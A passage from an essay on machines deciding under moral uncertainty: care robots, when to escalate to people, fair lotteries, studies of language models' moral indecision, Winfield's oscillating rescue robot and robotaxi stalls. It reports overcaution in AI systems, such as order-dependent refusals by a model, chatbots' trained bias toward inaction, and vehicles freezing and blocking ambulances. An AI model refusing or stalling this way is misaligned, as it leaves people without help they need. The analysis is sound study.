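A machine that weighs several moral views can favor one option by a tiny margin. Suppose the care robot averages its theories' scores and gets 60.2 for alerting a nurse and 60.0 for respecting the resident's refusal. Changing one credence by a hundredth could reverse the result, and nobody can justify a credence that precisely. The designers could have the robot act on the higher score anyway, with or without reporting how close the decision was, or they could have it decline to answer, pass the choice to a nurse, or toss a coin.

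A robot that declines to answer or passes the choice to a person does not always act, and one that tosses a coin is not deterministic. A robot that acts and reports its uncertainty can be decisive and deterministic, and it leaves people a record that the decision was close.

Reporting a close decision can prevent harm only if somebody reads the report in time. If the robot hides medicine in a resident's food and records that it almost left her alone, she may have eaten the food before anyone sees the record. Reporting works better for actions that people can reverse. Designers can also use a list of close decisions afterwards to find which credences they need to examine.

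### Advice and action

Showing doubt does little harm when a machine only gives advice. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to report a colleague's drinking can get the main considerations on each side and still make the decision herself. A care robot cannot just present the considerations, because doing nothing about the pill is itself one of the options it has to compare.

False confidence in an adviser is worse than too much doubt, though a person with a hard decision learns little from hearing that there is much to be said on both sides. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) cites an experiment in which ChatGPT gave inconsistent advice on dilemmas like the trolley problem, and the advice shifted people's moral judgments more than they realized. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so two people with the same problem can get opposite advice. Each sees one confident answer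 and cannot tell that it was partly due to chance.

### Leaving disputed decisions to people

Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, propose that machines should not make a decision if there is "no consensus at present among ethicists" about the right answer. They mean consensus about particular cases, so philosophers' disagreement over moral theories does not refute them. For example, they think a car that can take over from its driver should do so if the driver is about to hit someone and has not braked, but not if the driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital. They also expect people to agree more readily about how machines should treat us than about how we should treat each other.

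The World Economic Forum's *If Hollywood has taught us anything, it's that robots need ethics* (2016) applies a similar limit to whole areas of work. It recommends letting machines function autonomously only in areas where ethicists agree about acceptable behaviour, because otherwise the public may turn against all autonomous machines. This is much stricter than a limit on individual decisions. Ethicists probably agree about most of what a care robot does but disagree about some refusals of treatment. A limit on decisions would let the robot work in the home and pass the disputed refusals to a nurse, whereas a limit on areas might keep it out of the home.

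There is a good case for the narrower limit. A company that sells thousands of robots with the same answer to a disputed question settles that question for everyone who lives with the robots, whereas a nurse decides one case at a time, can notice details no programmer anticipated, and can explain her decision to the family afterwards.

But handing over a hard choice does not make it easier, because if ethicists disagree about a case, the nurse has no expert consensus to rely on either. The robot must also recognise that a case is disputed, which will be difficult if no ethicist has considered anything like it. And somebody has to decide how much agreement counts as a consensus.

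Susan Anderson has since relaxed the limit. In the discussion *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), she explains that she and Michael Anderson used to oppose autonomous machines wherever decisions concern life and death. She now makes an exception for driverless cars, because she expects them to kill fewer people than human drivers do, and she would let public opinion determine how they behave in a fatal crash. She considers this consistent with the old view because people will have chosen the rules in advance. But on that reading the limit excludes very little, since people choose the rules in advance for any machine with written principles.

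### When it is worth asking

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) gives a formula for when a machine should pass a decision to a person. If the machine's chance of being right is *p* and a wrong action causes a loss of *w*, the average loss from acting is (1 − *p*) × *w*. If the loss from taking up the person's time is *a*, the machine should ask whenever *p* is below 1 − *a*/*w*. For example, if a wrong action causes four times the loss of asking, the machine should ask unless it is at least 75 per cent likely to be right.

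The formula assumes that the person is never wrong, because DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju define the right answer as the one the person prefers. That definition suits film recommendations but not moral questions. If the person is right with probability *q*, asking is worthwhile only if (*q* − *p*) × *w* is greater than *a*. Suppose asking a nurse carries a loss of 1, a wrong action carries a loss of 4 and the robot is 70 per cent likely to be right. Acting without asking then has an average loss of 1.2. Asking an infallible nurse would reduce the loss to 1, but asking one who is right 85 per cent of the time would raise it to 1.6 (1 + 0.15 × 4). The home might still want the nurse to decide because she is the one who answers to the family, which the calculation leaves out.

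DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on four routine tasks: predicting hotel cancellations, approving loans, moderating comments and recommending films. They estimated how accurate each model's prediction had to be before the model acted on it more often than it asked a person. This threshold was 53 per cent for GPT-5-mini and 92 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick, and neither a model's size nor its developer predicted it. Six of the models also faced dilemmas from the Moral Machine survey and passed the choice to a person in 68 to 100 per cent of cases.

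Training can correct the thresholds. After fine-tuning, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, followed the formula almost perfectly, even on a task it had not trained on. But the prompts had stated how accurate its prediction was likely to be. When the researchers removed those figures, the model invented its own and its score fell to about 84 per cent. Nobody can supply such a figure in a moral dilemma, so a robot that had learned the formula would still lack the main number required to use it.

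The best person to ask is often the one the decision affects. When a resident refuses a pill, the robot can ask why, and the reason, such as nausea, may remove the conflict. Some language models already ask questions often. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, gave six models everyday requests that conflicted mildly with common values, such as writing a cheerful reply to a grieving friend. Claude Opus 4.7 asked for clarification in 60 per cent of cases and Llama 3.3 in 42 per cent, while the other four did so in 5 per cent or fewer.

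### Fair lotteries

The main argument for tossing a coin is that it is fair. Suppose two residents have equally strong claims to the last seat on an outing. Whoever stays behind can complain that her claim was just as strong. The robot cannot divide the seat, but it can come closest to treating the claims equally by giving each resident an equal chance of getting it.

Breaking ties in a fixed order would be deterministic but less fair. If the robot uses alphabetical order and the same tie occurs 20 times a year, Mrs Adams goes on 20 outings and Mrs Young on none. According to *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), when people's stated preferences leave a question open, language models also tend to fill the gap with predictable assumptions, such as completing a partial list alphabetically. Offering them an explicit "uncertain" option stopped this in some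 settings but not others.

Taking turns is often better than either method. A robot that records who had the previous turn can be fair over time and still be deterministic, because past turns are among its inputs. Lotteries make most sense when the choice won't recur, as when two patients need the same kidney.

The fairness argument applies to people's claims, not to moral theories. If the robot tosses a coin between utilitarianism and a theory of rights, neither theory suffers an injustice by losing. In the case of the pill there is only one resident, so a coin toss would not make the decision fairer to anyone and would only leave her treatment to chance.

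Even between people, the claims are rarely exactly equal. If one patient would gain ten years from a kidney and another ten years and a month, many people would still think it fair to toss a coin, but most would not if the second patient would gain twenty years. A weighted lottery, with odds of two to one in that case, gives the patient with the weaker claim some chance. But one time in three the kidney would then go to the patient who would benefit half as much, which someone who cares mainly about outcomes will see as a waste.

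A coin toss can also end a deliberation. Michael Anderson suggests in the 2021 discussion that if competing duties are very closely matched, the machine can choose either when its time runs out. He quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying that "Ethics is what you do when you run out of time."

Designers who want a lottery should use a proper random number generator, and record its output so that an inspector can check the result, rather than ask a language model to pick at random. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) tested five models in games that reward unpredictable play, and concluded that their ability to randomise on purpose was neither consistent nor robust. A model's own values may also influence a choice it presents as random, a concern that *Value Leakage* (2026) investigates. If such a choice favoured younger patients, for example, it would look like a fair lottery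 but patients would not have equal chances.

### How often people and language models hesitate

Early evidence suggested that language models were often undecided about hard moral questions. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested 28 models, including GPT-4 and early versions of Claude, on 680 ambiguous scenarios, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother to die, and 687 clear ones. Most models chose the commonsense action in the clear scenarios and had no firm preference in the ambiguous ones. But a model can appear undecided either because it gives mixed answers to the same question or because it answers confidently each time but changes its answer with the wording. Only the first could indicate doubt about the dilemma itself, and Scherrer and colleagues measured the two separately.

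Newer models are more decisive. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tested 22 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, on 302 of the ambiguous scenarios. Nineteen of the models leaned towards obeying the moral rule at stake, and for most developers the newer models leaned further that way. But adding a detail, such as that the people in danger were the agent's own family, typically made a model 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule.

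*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed comparison with people, using 14 questions from an earlier study of human participants. Each question describes two patients by age, drinking habits and number of dependants, and asks which should get the only available kidney. The researchers put the full set 60 times to each of nine models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, two DeepSeek models and three versions of Gemini. People went against the majority choice in 17.3 per cent of their answers. The models went against their own usual choice in 0.2 per cent (Llama) to 6.2 per cent (Claude) of their answers.

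These percentages measure how varied the answers were, not how much anyone hesitated. The human figure would be the same if 17.3 per cent of people were certain that the less popular patient should get the kidney. The researchers tested hesitation more directly by adding the option of tossing a coin. People chose it fairly evenly across the questions, while the models rarely chose it at all. Claude chose it most among the models, but still much less than people did. Replacing the coin with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made some difference to Claude and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but indecision remained rare.

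Making a model's output more random did not make its choices vary much either. Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model picks a less likely word. At twice the normal temperature, GPT-4o still chose the same patient in all ten runs on 12 of the 14 questions. A model that does toss coins may be giving a fixed response. When the researchers asked each question in a fresh conversation, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the coin every time for two pairs of patients who differed only in how much they drank.

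Dickerson and colleagues then fine-tuned four smaller open models (two versions of Gemma, one of Llama and one of Qwen) on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, and tested them on further decisions by the same people. The original models never chose to toss a coin. The fine-tuned ones often did, but more than 60 per cent of their indecisive answers came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75 per cent of the cases where the person had been indecisive.

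This result is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because they saw descriptions of the patients but not of the person deciding. Suppose that a quarter of people toss a coin for any given pair of patients, and that a model does the same a quarter of the time. The model would toss a coin exactly as often as people do, yet in 75 per cent of the cases where it tossed one, the person would have made a choice, and it would miss 75 per cent of the cases where the person had tossed one. Some of the errors may therefore reflect differences between people that no model could predict from the patients alone. Qwen predicted 65.8 per cent of the decisions correctly, about the same as two simpler programs that the researchers trained only on these data.

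*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a later study, also asked models to allocate medical treatment and gave them a third option, but found the opposite pattern. Models chose the third option in 79.3 per cent of trials when it was "decide randomly", 73.5 per cent when it was "flip a coin" and 59.1 per cent when it was "decline to choose". The questions differed from those in the kidney study, and the models' readiness to leave a choice to chance evidently depends on what they are asked to allocate and how. Language models therefore do not always give a definite verdict. But leaving four out of five decisions to chance is not obviously an improvement, unless the patients' claims were close enough to justify it.

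None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026, and the nearest evidence concerns gambles, not moral dilemmas. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports that on one task Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 89 per cent of the time when the gamble was listed first and 1 per cent when the safe option was. Two earlier Anthropic models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, never refused. Refusals that depend on the order of the options are not a sign of doubt about the choice. If a care robot referred decisions to a person on this basis, she would waste time on easy cases and never hear about some of the hard ones.

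### Whether added noise is moral uncertainty

In *Dropouts in Confidence*, Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025) tried to make 32 open models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi, Mistral and Vicuna families less confident when answering dilemmas like those in the Moral Machine survey. The dilemmas covered nine moral dimensions, such as the number of people at risk, their ages and whether the car has to swerve. While a model was answering, the researchers applied dropout to its attention, the mechanism that determines how much each word in a text influences the processing of the others. Dropout switched off a random 5 or 10 per cent of these influences.

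Nine numbers, one for each dimension, summarise each model's preferences, and another nine summarise those of the people in the survey. The distance between the two lists (the square root of the sum of the squared differences) measures how far the model's preferences are from people's.

| Model | Distance without dropout | Distance with 10 per cent dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.686 | 0.522 |
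| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.703 | 0.550 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.808 | 1.300 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.303 | 1.339 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.170 | 1.291 |

With 10 per cent dropout, 24 of the 32 models moved closer to people, seven moved further away and one stayed at the same distance. Kwon and colleagues conclude that reducing overconfidence can bring models closer to human moral intuitions.

Their own measurements make this doubtful. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is 0 when a model is certain to choose one option and 1 when it is equally likely to choose either. Suppose a model has a 0.9 probability of choosing the first option in each of two dilemmas. Its entropy is about 0.47, both in each dilemma and overall. If the probability is instead 0.9 in one dilemma and 0.1 in the other, the model is just as confident about each, but its average probability is 0.5, so its overall entropy rises to 1. The difference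 between the overall entropy and the average entropy within each dilemma, here about 0.53, is called mutual information. It measures how much the model's choice depends on the dilemma.

Dropout raised the overall entropy, but almost all of the increase was in mutual information, and the average entropy within each dilemma barely changed. So on average the models were about as confident about each dilemma as before, but their answers varied more from one dilemma to the next. In at least one model, dropout reversed a preference. Qwen3 8B tended to save the smaller group of people without dropout and the larger group with it. Most people would consider that a better answer, but dropout changed the model's verdict without making it more hesitant.

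Noise could also improve the distance score simply by weakening exaggerated preferences. Suppose people's preference for sparing the young is 0.3, on a scale where 0 means no preference, and a model's is 0.9. If the model tossed a coin in half of the dilemmas, its preference would fall to 0.45 and the gap would shrink from 0.6 to 0.15, with no improvement in how it reasons about why age might or might not matter.

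Moral uncertainty should respond to reasons. A nurse in moral doubt can say what she is unsure about, and a good argument might resolve her doubt. She is also more doubtful about some questions than others. In the Moral Machine survey, people strongly favoured saving more lives but were divided over whether the car should swerve or stay on course. Most of the models Kwon and colleagues tested were about equally confident on both questions. Randomly switching off parts of a model does not give it reasons for doubt. Kwon and colleagues would prefer models to learn uncertainty from their training data, and warn that more variable choices may be undesirable when the stakes are high.

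### Whether to match the spread of human opinion

Both the kidney study and the dropout study treat closeness to human answers as an improvement. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) apply the same standard to real dilemmas. They collected 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, along with 51,776 judgments by other users. They asked ten models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Llama, Mistral and Qwen, to judge each case as many times as people had. For each case, they compared the share of "acceptable" verdicts from people with the model's share.

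The shares were close only where people largely agreed. When opinion was almost evenly split, the average gap was about 0.34 for the GPT models. A gap of that size would arise if half of people found someone's behaviour acceptable and a model found it acceptable 84 per cent of the time.

But any machine that gives a definite verdict would show this pattern. If a machine always gives the majority's answer, the gap is 0.05 when 95 per cent of people agree and 0.45 when 55 per cent agree. The machine could be right in every case and still score badly on the disputed ones. The gap therefore reveals a fault only if a machine ought to reproduce the spread of human opinion.

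Dickerson and colleagues argue that a system should not always give the same kind of answer to a moral dilemma, at least when many people rely on it. If a hospital consults the same model about thousands of patients and always gets the same kind of answer, a view that a sixth of the population holds will never affect a decision. The model's answer may also look authoritative when it is only one of several that reasonable people would give.

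These are good reasons for a machine to tell people about disagreement, but not for it to decide at random in proportion to their answers. A machine that matched the human answers about kidneys would give the organ to the less popular patient about one time in six. Most people would think that decision wrong, and accurate overall statistics would be little comfort to the patient who lost the kidney. Some of the variation in people's answers also comes from carelessness or prejudice. One of the nine dimensions in the dropout study is social status. If people favour doctors over the homeless, a model that treats them equally will match people's answers less closely and get a worse score for what looks like a virtue. In the 2021 discussion, Susan Anderson similarly objects to copying human values into machines, because she thinks we can do better than that.

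Models can match people's verdicts without sharing their reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with the majority of human judges in about 88 per cent of cases, but based their verdicts on a different mix of moral grounds. Russo and colleagues found that ten values, led by autonomy and care, made up 81.6 per cent of the values that models mentioned, compared with 35.2 per cent for people's ten most common values. A model that relies on so few values may overlook the consideration that matters most to the person asking for advice.

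A machine that gives advice can describe the spread of opinion without varying its own answers to match. It could tell everyone who asks that people are about evenly divided over a case like this one, and give the same main reasons on each side. Dickerson and colleagues similarly recommend that a system show several plausible recommendations and how common each one is.

When a machine has to act, a better goal is for it to hesitate for the right reasons, which designers can test without knowing which moral theory is correct. A care robot should call the nurse more often as the scores of its options get closer and as the consequences of a mistake become more serious. It should call less often once the resident has explained why she refuses the pill. The order in which the options are listed should make no difference.

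## What it costs to do nothing

In an emergency, a machine's delay in choosing can do more harm than any of the options it is comparing, even if it has good reasons to hesitate. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes an experiment with small wheeled robots that showed how this can happen.

### A robot that kept switching

The rescuer, robot A, crosses a floor of 2.2 by 1.8 metres on its way to a goal. Part of the floor is a virtual hole, 60 centimetres square. A second robot, H, is heading straight for the hole and stands in for a person who can't see it. Every half second, a simulator predicts what would happen to both robots over the following ten seconds for each of about 30 actions that A could take next. The program then scores the danger to each robot.

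Winfield and colleagues illustrate the scoring with a simpler case involving a human and a robot with four possible actions. A score of 0 means safe and 10 means fatal.

| Robot's action | Danger to the robot | Danger to the person | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |
| Go straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Turn right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person before she reaches the hole |
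| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action that leaves the person in the least danger, so here it turns right and bumps into her. Standing still doesn't get a better score for being inaction. It scores 10, the same as turning left, because the person falls in both cases.

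When A had only one robot to rescue, it succeeded every time. A cut across H's path, and H's collision avoidance then steered H away from the hole.

The researchers then added a second stand-in, H2, at the same distance from the hole as H. In 33 runs, A saved one of the two in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14, for a total of 22 rescues out of a possible 66. Winfield (2014) writes in a blog post that A clearly had time to rescue one of them. The videos showed A setting off towards one robot, detecting the danger to the other almost immediately and turning round. If there was time for one rescue in every run, A would have saved at least 33 robots by picking either one and sticking with it.

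Suppose A is six seconds away from each robot, in opposite directions, and both robots will reach the hole in ten seconds. If A spends more than four seconds going back and forth near its starting point, it can no longer reach either of them in time.

A could not keep to a choice because the simulator restarted every half second, with no record of which robot A had set out to save. In the trial with one robot in danger, restarting helped because the simulator assumed that H would travel in a perfectly straight line, and frequent restarts corrected the resulting errors. With two robots in danger, a restart could reverse the previous decision.

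Winfield and colleagues deliberately gave A no rule for ties, because they thought such a rule should be based on ethics rather than engineering. That was reasonable for an experiment meant to present a balanced dilemma. But a rule for exact ties might not have solved the problem. The two robots' positions are never perfectly symmetrical, so the program could slightly favour H at one moment and H2 half a second later. A needed a rule against switching unless the benefit outweighed the time lost. Engineers can write that rule without deciding whose life matters more, and it would work equally well if A had first chosen by tossing a coin.

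Moral doubt played no part in the failure. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?*, Winfield describes robot A's ethics as consequentialist, and A had no other moral view. It also had an action to take at every moment, which is most of what Della Foresta asks of a machine, but those actions did not result in a rescue. A designer who wants a definite verdict every time should therefore require a verdict on a whole plan and make the machine somewhat resistant to abandoning it.

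### Doing harm and allowing harm

Winfield's rule treats harm that the robot causes the same as harm that it fails to prevent. Many people think the two are morally different. The philosopher Philippa Foot compared two rescues. In one, a driver hurrying to save five people from drowning passes someone else who will die without help. In the other, the only way to reach the five is to drive over a person trapped on the road. Although one person dies and five live in both cases, most people think the driver may pass the first person but may not run over the second.

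James Rachels argued in 1975 that the difference between killing and letting die has no moral importance in itself. He imagined two men who would each inherit money if a young cousin died. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones goes in to do the same, but the boy has slipped, hit his head and fallen face down in the water, so Jones watches him drown. Jones seems no better than Smith. This is good evidence that allowing a death can be as bad as causing one, but weaker evidence that the distinction never matters, because both men wanted the boy dead and Jones could have saved him with no effort. In Foot's cases, the driver has good motives and the distinction still seems to matter.

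Designers who are unsure whether causing harm is worse than allowing it can include their doubt in the scores. Suppose a robot can save someone from a danger of 10 only by exposing a bystander to a danger of 4. The designers have a credence of 0.5 that causing harm is three times as bad as allowing it, and 0.5 that the two are equally bad. If the scores are comparable between these views, harm that the robot causes counts double on average (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1). The bystander's danger then counts as 8, which is less than 10, so the robot should intervene. If the designers were certain of the first view, it would count as 12, and the robot should not intervene.

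The distinction gives less support to stopping than it might seem to, because a machine that stops is not always merely allowing harm. Consider three situations:

- A care robot on its way to the laundry passes a resident who has fallen, and does nothing. She is no worse off than if the home had never bought the robot.
- The home has dismissed its night nurse because the robot patrols the corridors. If the robot does nothing when the resident falls, she is worse off than she was before the robot came.
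- The robot stops in a doorway and a nurse cannot get past it to reach her. The robot is now part of the cause of the harm, even though it is motionless.

Someone who thinks allowing harm is less serious than causing it can more easily accept the robot's inaction in the laundry case than in the other two. A car that stops in front of an ambulance resembles the robot in the doorway.

The designer also differs from a bystander who freezes, because she chooses the robot's default months in advance and can estimate how often the robot will use it. Programming it to stand still whenever two duties conflict is itself an act, and she can foresee that some residents will go without help as a result. She must therefore justify that default as she would any other.

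The distinction between causing harm and allowing it may still matter when a machine is involved. A designer also acts when she writes the rule "never push anyone into the water", but people who accept the distinction can still think the rule is good, even if someone occasionally drowns because of it. She is responsible for the rule, but that doesn't settle whether it should treat causing harm as worse than allowing it.

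### Language models' preference for inaction

Designers who use a language model to make moral choices may get a default of inaction that nobody chose. In *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (PNAS, 2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared the answers of several GPT-4-generation models to 22 dilemmas with those of a representative sample of 285 people in the US. In the dilemmas that set a moral rule against the option with the best overall results, the models usually favoured inaction, and more strongly than people did.

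A second study, with 474 people, confirmed this and found another bias. Unlike the people, most of the models tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question, so rewording it could reverse their advice. A third study, with 491 people and everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, found both biases again.

These two biases are easy to confuse. Suppose a model answers "no" 80 times out of 100 when asked "Should I report my colleague?" and 60 times out of 100 when asked "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?" It recommends silence in 80 per cent of its answers to the first question but only 40 per cent of its answers to the second. The average is 60 per cent, a mild preference for inaction. The 40-percentage-point difference comes from the wording, and no view about the distinction between causing and allowing harm could justify it.

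Cheung, Maier and Lieder also compared models with and without the additional training that turns a language model into a chatbot, and concluded that this training was the likely source of the biases. A developer may train a chatbot to be cautious because a refusal seems harmless in a conversation. If the same model controls a care robot, a refusal may leave someone lying on the floor.

### When to stop deliberating

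Deliberation is worthwhile if it is likely enough to turn up something better. Kasenberg and colleagues note that a robot looking for a way out of an apparent dilemma needs a cut-off that leaves it enough time to carry out the least bad plan it has found. They do not give a formula, but a simple rule follows from weighing the benefit of more searching against its cost. The robot should keep searching only while

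*chance of finding a better option × harm that option would avoid > added harm of delay*.

Suppose a resident has chest pain and tells a care robot not to call an ambulance. Its designers have decided that it should call one anyway unless it finds a better option, and they score the harm of overriding her at 10. It would be better to get her agreement, perhaps by putting her daughter on the phone. The robot could try this for a few minutes, but the risk from her heart rises while it tries. The chances in the table apply if the robot has not succeeded in the earlier minutes.

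| Minute | Chance of getting her agreement | Expected harm avoided | Added harm of delay | Keep trying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 4.0 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 1.0 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 2.0 | No |

The robot should try for two minutes and then call the ambulance.

All these numbers are rough, and the harm of overriding her is a moral judgment on which people will differ. But even people who disagree strongly about autonomy may nearly agree on when the robot should stop trying and call the ambulance. If someone scores that harm at 2, the expected harm avoided is 0.8 in the first minute and 0.4 in the second, so the robot should stop after one minute. If someone else scores it at 15, the expected harm avoided in the third minute is 1.5, which is still less than the harm of delay, so the robot should stop after two.

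The rule can also stop a search too early if the robot considers only one minute at a time. Suppose it always takes two minutes to get the daughter to the phone, and she then has a 50 per cent chance of persuading her mother. The chance of success in the first minute is 0, so the robot would give up at once. Over both minutes, the expected harm avoided is 5 and the added harm is 1.5, so it should wait. Designers need to compare searches of different lengths as well as the next minute.

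Sometimes delay does no harm until a deadline. In the runaway train example, the switch works equally well at any time before the train reaches the junction. If operating it takes two seconds, the agent can spend the first eight of its ten seconds looking for a way to save everyone.

Winfield's robot was in a different position, because the two robots were in equal danger and delay was harmful from the start. Comparing them again could not avoid any harm, so the left side of the rule was zero and A should have immediately stopped comparing them. Looking for a way to save both could have been valuable, but A could have done that while moving towards one of them.

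### Robotaxis that stop and wait

Automated vehicles already stop in public places when their software is uncertain how to proceed. If a vehicle cannot continue safely, it tries to reach a stopped state that engineers call a minimal risk condition. A vehicle may also wait where it is while it requests guidance from a remote worker. In San Francisco in December 2025, many robotaxis waited this way at the same time.

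On 20 December, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where every driver must stop and then take turns. But a car sometimes sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is making the safest choice. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked during smaller power cuts. This time the cars sent so many requests that a backlog built up, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

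San Francisco's transportation authority reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes during a power cut caused by a substation fire (SFCTA, 2026). Workers had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that each of the 1,500 cars was out of action for at least two minutes, and that one emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's hotline. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* quotes testimony from the city's emergency management director that dispatchers called the hotline 31 times in all.

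Waymo also says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. This shows that they could usually manage without help, but it does not give a failure rate, because the 7,000 are crossings and the 1,500 are cars, and a car that stalled once may have crossed many other junctions.

When a single car requests confirmation, the delay is short. The delay grows with the number of cars making requests, and a power cut makes them all uncertain about the same thing at the same time. Waymo told the city in March 2026 that it had 70 remote workers for about 3,000 vehicles across the country. If 1,500 cars requested help at once and all 70 workers were free, each worker would have about 21 requests. At 30 seconds per request, the last cars would wait more than ten minutes. A threshold for requesting confirmation that suits a single car can therefore be far too low for a fleet.

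Stalled cars can also prolong each other's delays. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. A remote worker who deals with each car separately may tell one to move while the car in front of it is still waiting for an answer.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also suspended its service during the power cut and had its cars pull over and park. A parked car is as inactive as one stopped in a junction, but it does not block an ambulance.

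### Warnings and fines

Other cities had similar problems. KQED reports that, the day before San Francisco's hearing about the power cut, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. In July 2026, the US road safety regulator wrote to the developers of driverless vehicles about what it called a clear pattern of interference with emergency crews (NHTSA, 2026). The letter describes vehicles that blocked ambulances and firefighters, drove straight into emergency scenes, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. In it, the regulator rejects the excuse that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". Some of these vehicles did harm by stopping and others by carrying on, so the regulator was not simply asking for cars that stop less often.

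California went further with a law that its governor signed on 30 September 2026 and that takes effect in July 2028. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), a court may fine a company up to $10,000 for each commercial vehicle that obstructs or interferes with emergency operations for more than 30 minutes after an official asks the company to send a technician. The court must consider how serious the obstruction was and whether the company has a record of obstructions, and it may consider causes outside the company's control.

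The 30-minute limit is long for someone having a heart attack, and a car could block an ambulance for 20 minutes without its owner facing this fine. It is also unclear when the clock would start for a dispatcher who is still on hold. Other parts of the law fill some of these gaps. A company that fails to send a technician immediately may face a smaller fine of up to $5,000 per violation. To address the backlog, companies must also have enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous requests that their own planning identifies, and enough staff to respond immediately.

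### When moving made things worse

The case of Cruise, then another robotaxi company in San Francisco, shows that cars should not always keep moving. According to a California State Assembly background paper, in August 2023 Cruise cars blocked emergency crews and froze at junctions, and one collided with a fire engine. Cruise agreed to halve its fleet. On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian, knocked her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

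Pulling over is normally a good response to a minor collision because it clears the road. It is also what Waymo's cars needed to do during the San Francisco power cut. But the Cruise car pulled over because its program had misjudged the collision and had not detected the woman underneath. Staying where it was would have blocked a lane but spared her further injury. Neither stopping in place nor pulling over would have been right in both cases.

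None of these incidents was a moral dilemma. Waymo's cars could have crossed the dark junctions carefully or parked at the kerb without violating any moral requirement, and the Cruise car could have stayed still. The cars were uncertain or wrong about the facts, and nothing suggests that conflicting moral views stopped any of them. The incidents still matter to designers who want a machine to stop and call a person when its moral views conflict, because they show the problems that stopping can cause, whatever the reason for it.

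A machine that can be unsure what to do needs a fallback that takes account of its surroundings. Before a care robot stops to wait for a nurse, it could check that nobody is caught against it and move out of any doorway. It also needs a time limit and a second plan in case the nurse does not answer. The designers should test that plan with every robot in the building calling for help at once, since a fire alarm or power cut could leave them all unsure at the same time.

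## Whether self-driving cars can ignore moral dilemmas

The robotaxis that stalled in San Francisco had trouble with dark traffic lights, which is a technical problem rather than a moral one. Many engineers and some philosophers expect most problems for self-driving cars to be of this kind. If the cars almost never have to choose between lives, their designers could ignore moral dilemmas and concentrate on better sensors and brakes.

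Most of the dispute concerns trolley cases for cars. In these cases, as Keeling (2019) describes them in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, the car has two possible actions, the outcome of each is certain, and neither protects everyone. In one well-known case, the car can drive on and kill five pedestrians or swerve and kill its own passenger.

### How rare and how uncertain forced choices are

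The claim that such cases are rare is based more on reasoning about crashes than on counting them. *The folly of trolleys* (Roff, 2018) gives US totals of more than 5.5 million crashes and 30,000 deaths a year. Most crashes therefore kill nobody, but the totals don't show how often a driver could have chosen the victim.

The early crashes of self-driving cars did not resemble trolley cases. *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) lists several. By 2015, there had been about 20 minor crashes in which people in ordinary cars bumped into self-driving ones. In 2016, a Google car collided with a bus, and a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a white truck that its sensors had not distinguished from the bright sky. In 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street in Tempe, Arizona. According to Lab Manager's *To Crash or Swerve?*,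 the Uber car could have stopped in three seconds but did not begin emergency braking until 1.3 seconds before impact. It needed to brake sooner, regardless of its designers' views on ethics.

But a dilemma that is rare for each driver can be common across a country. If one US crash in 10,000 involved a real choice between victims, there would be 550 such crashes a year.

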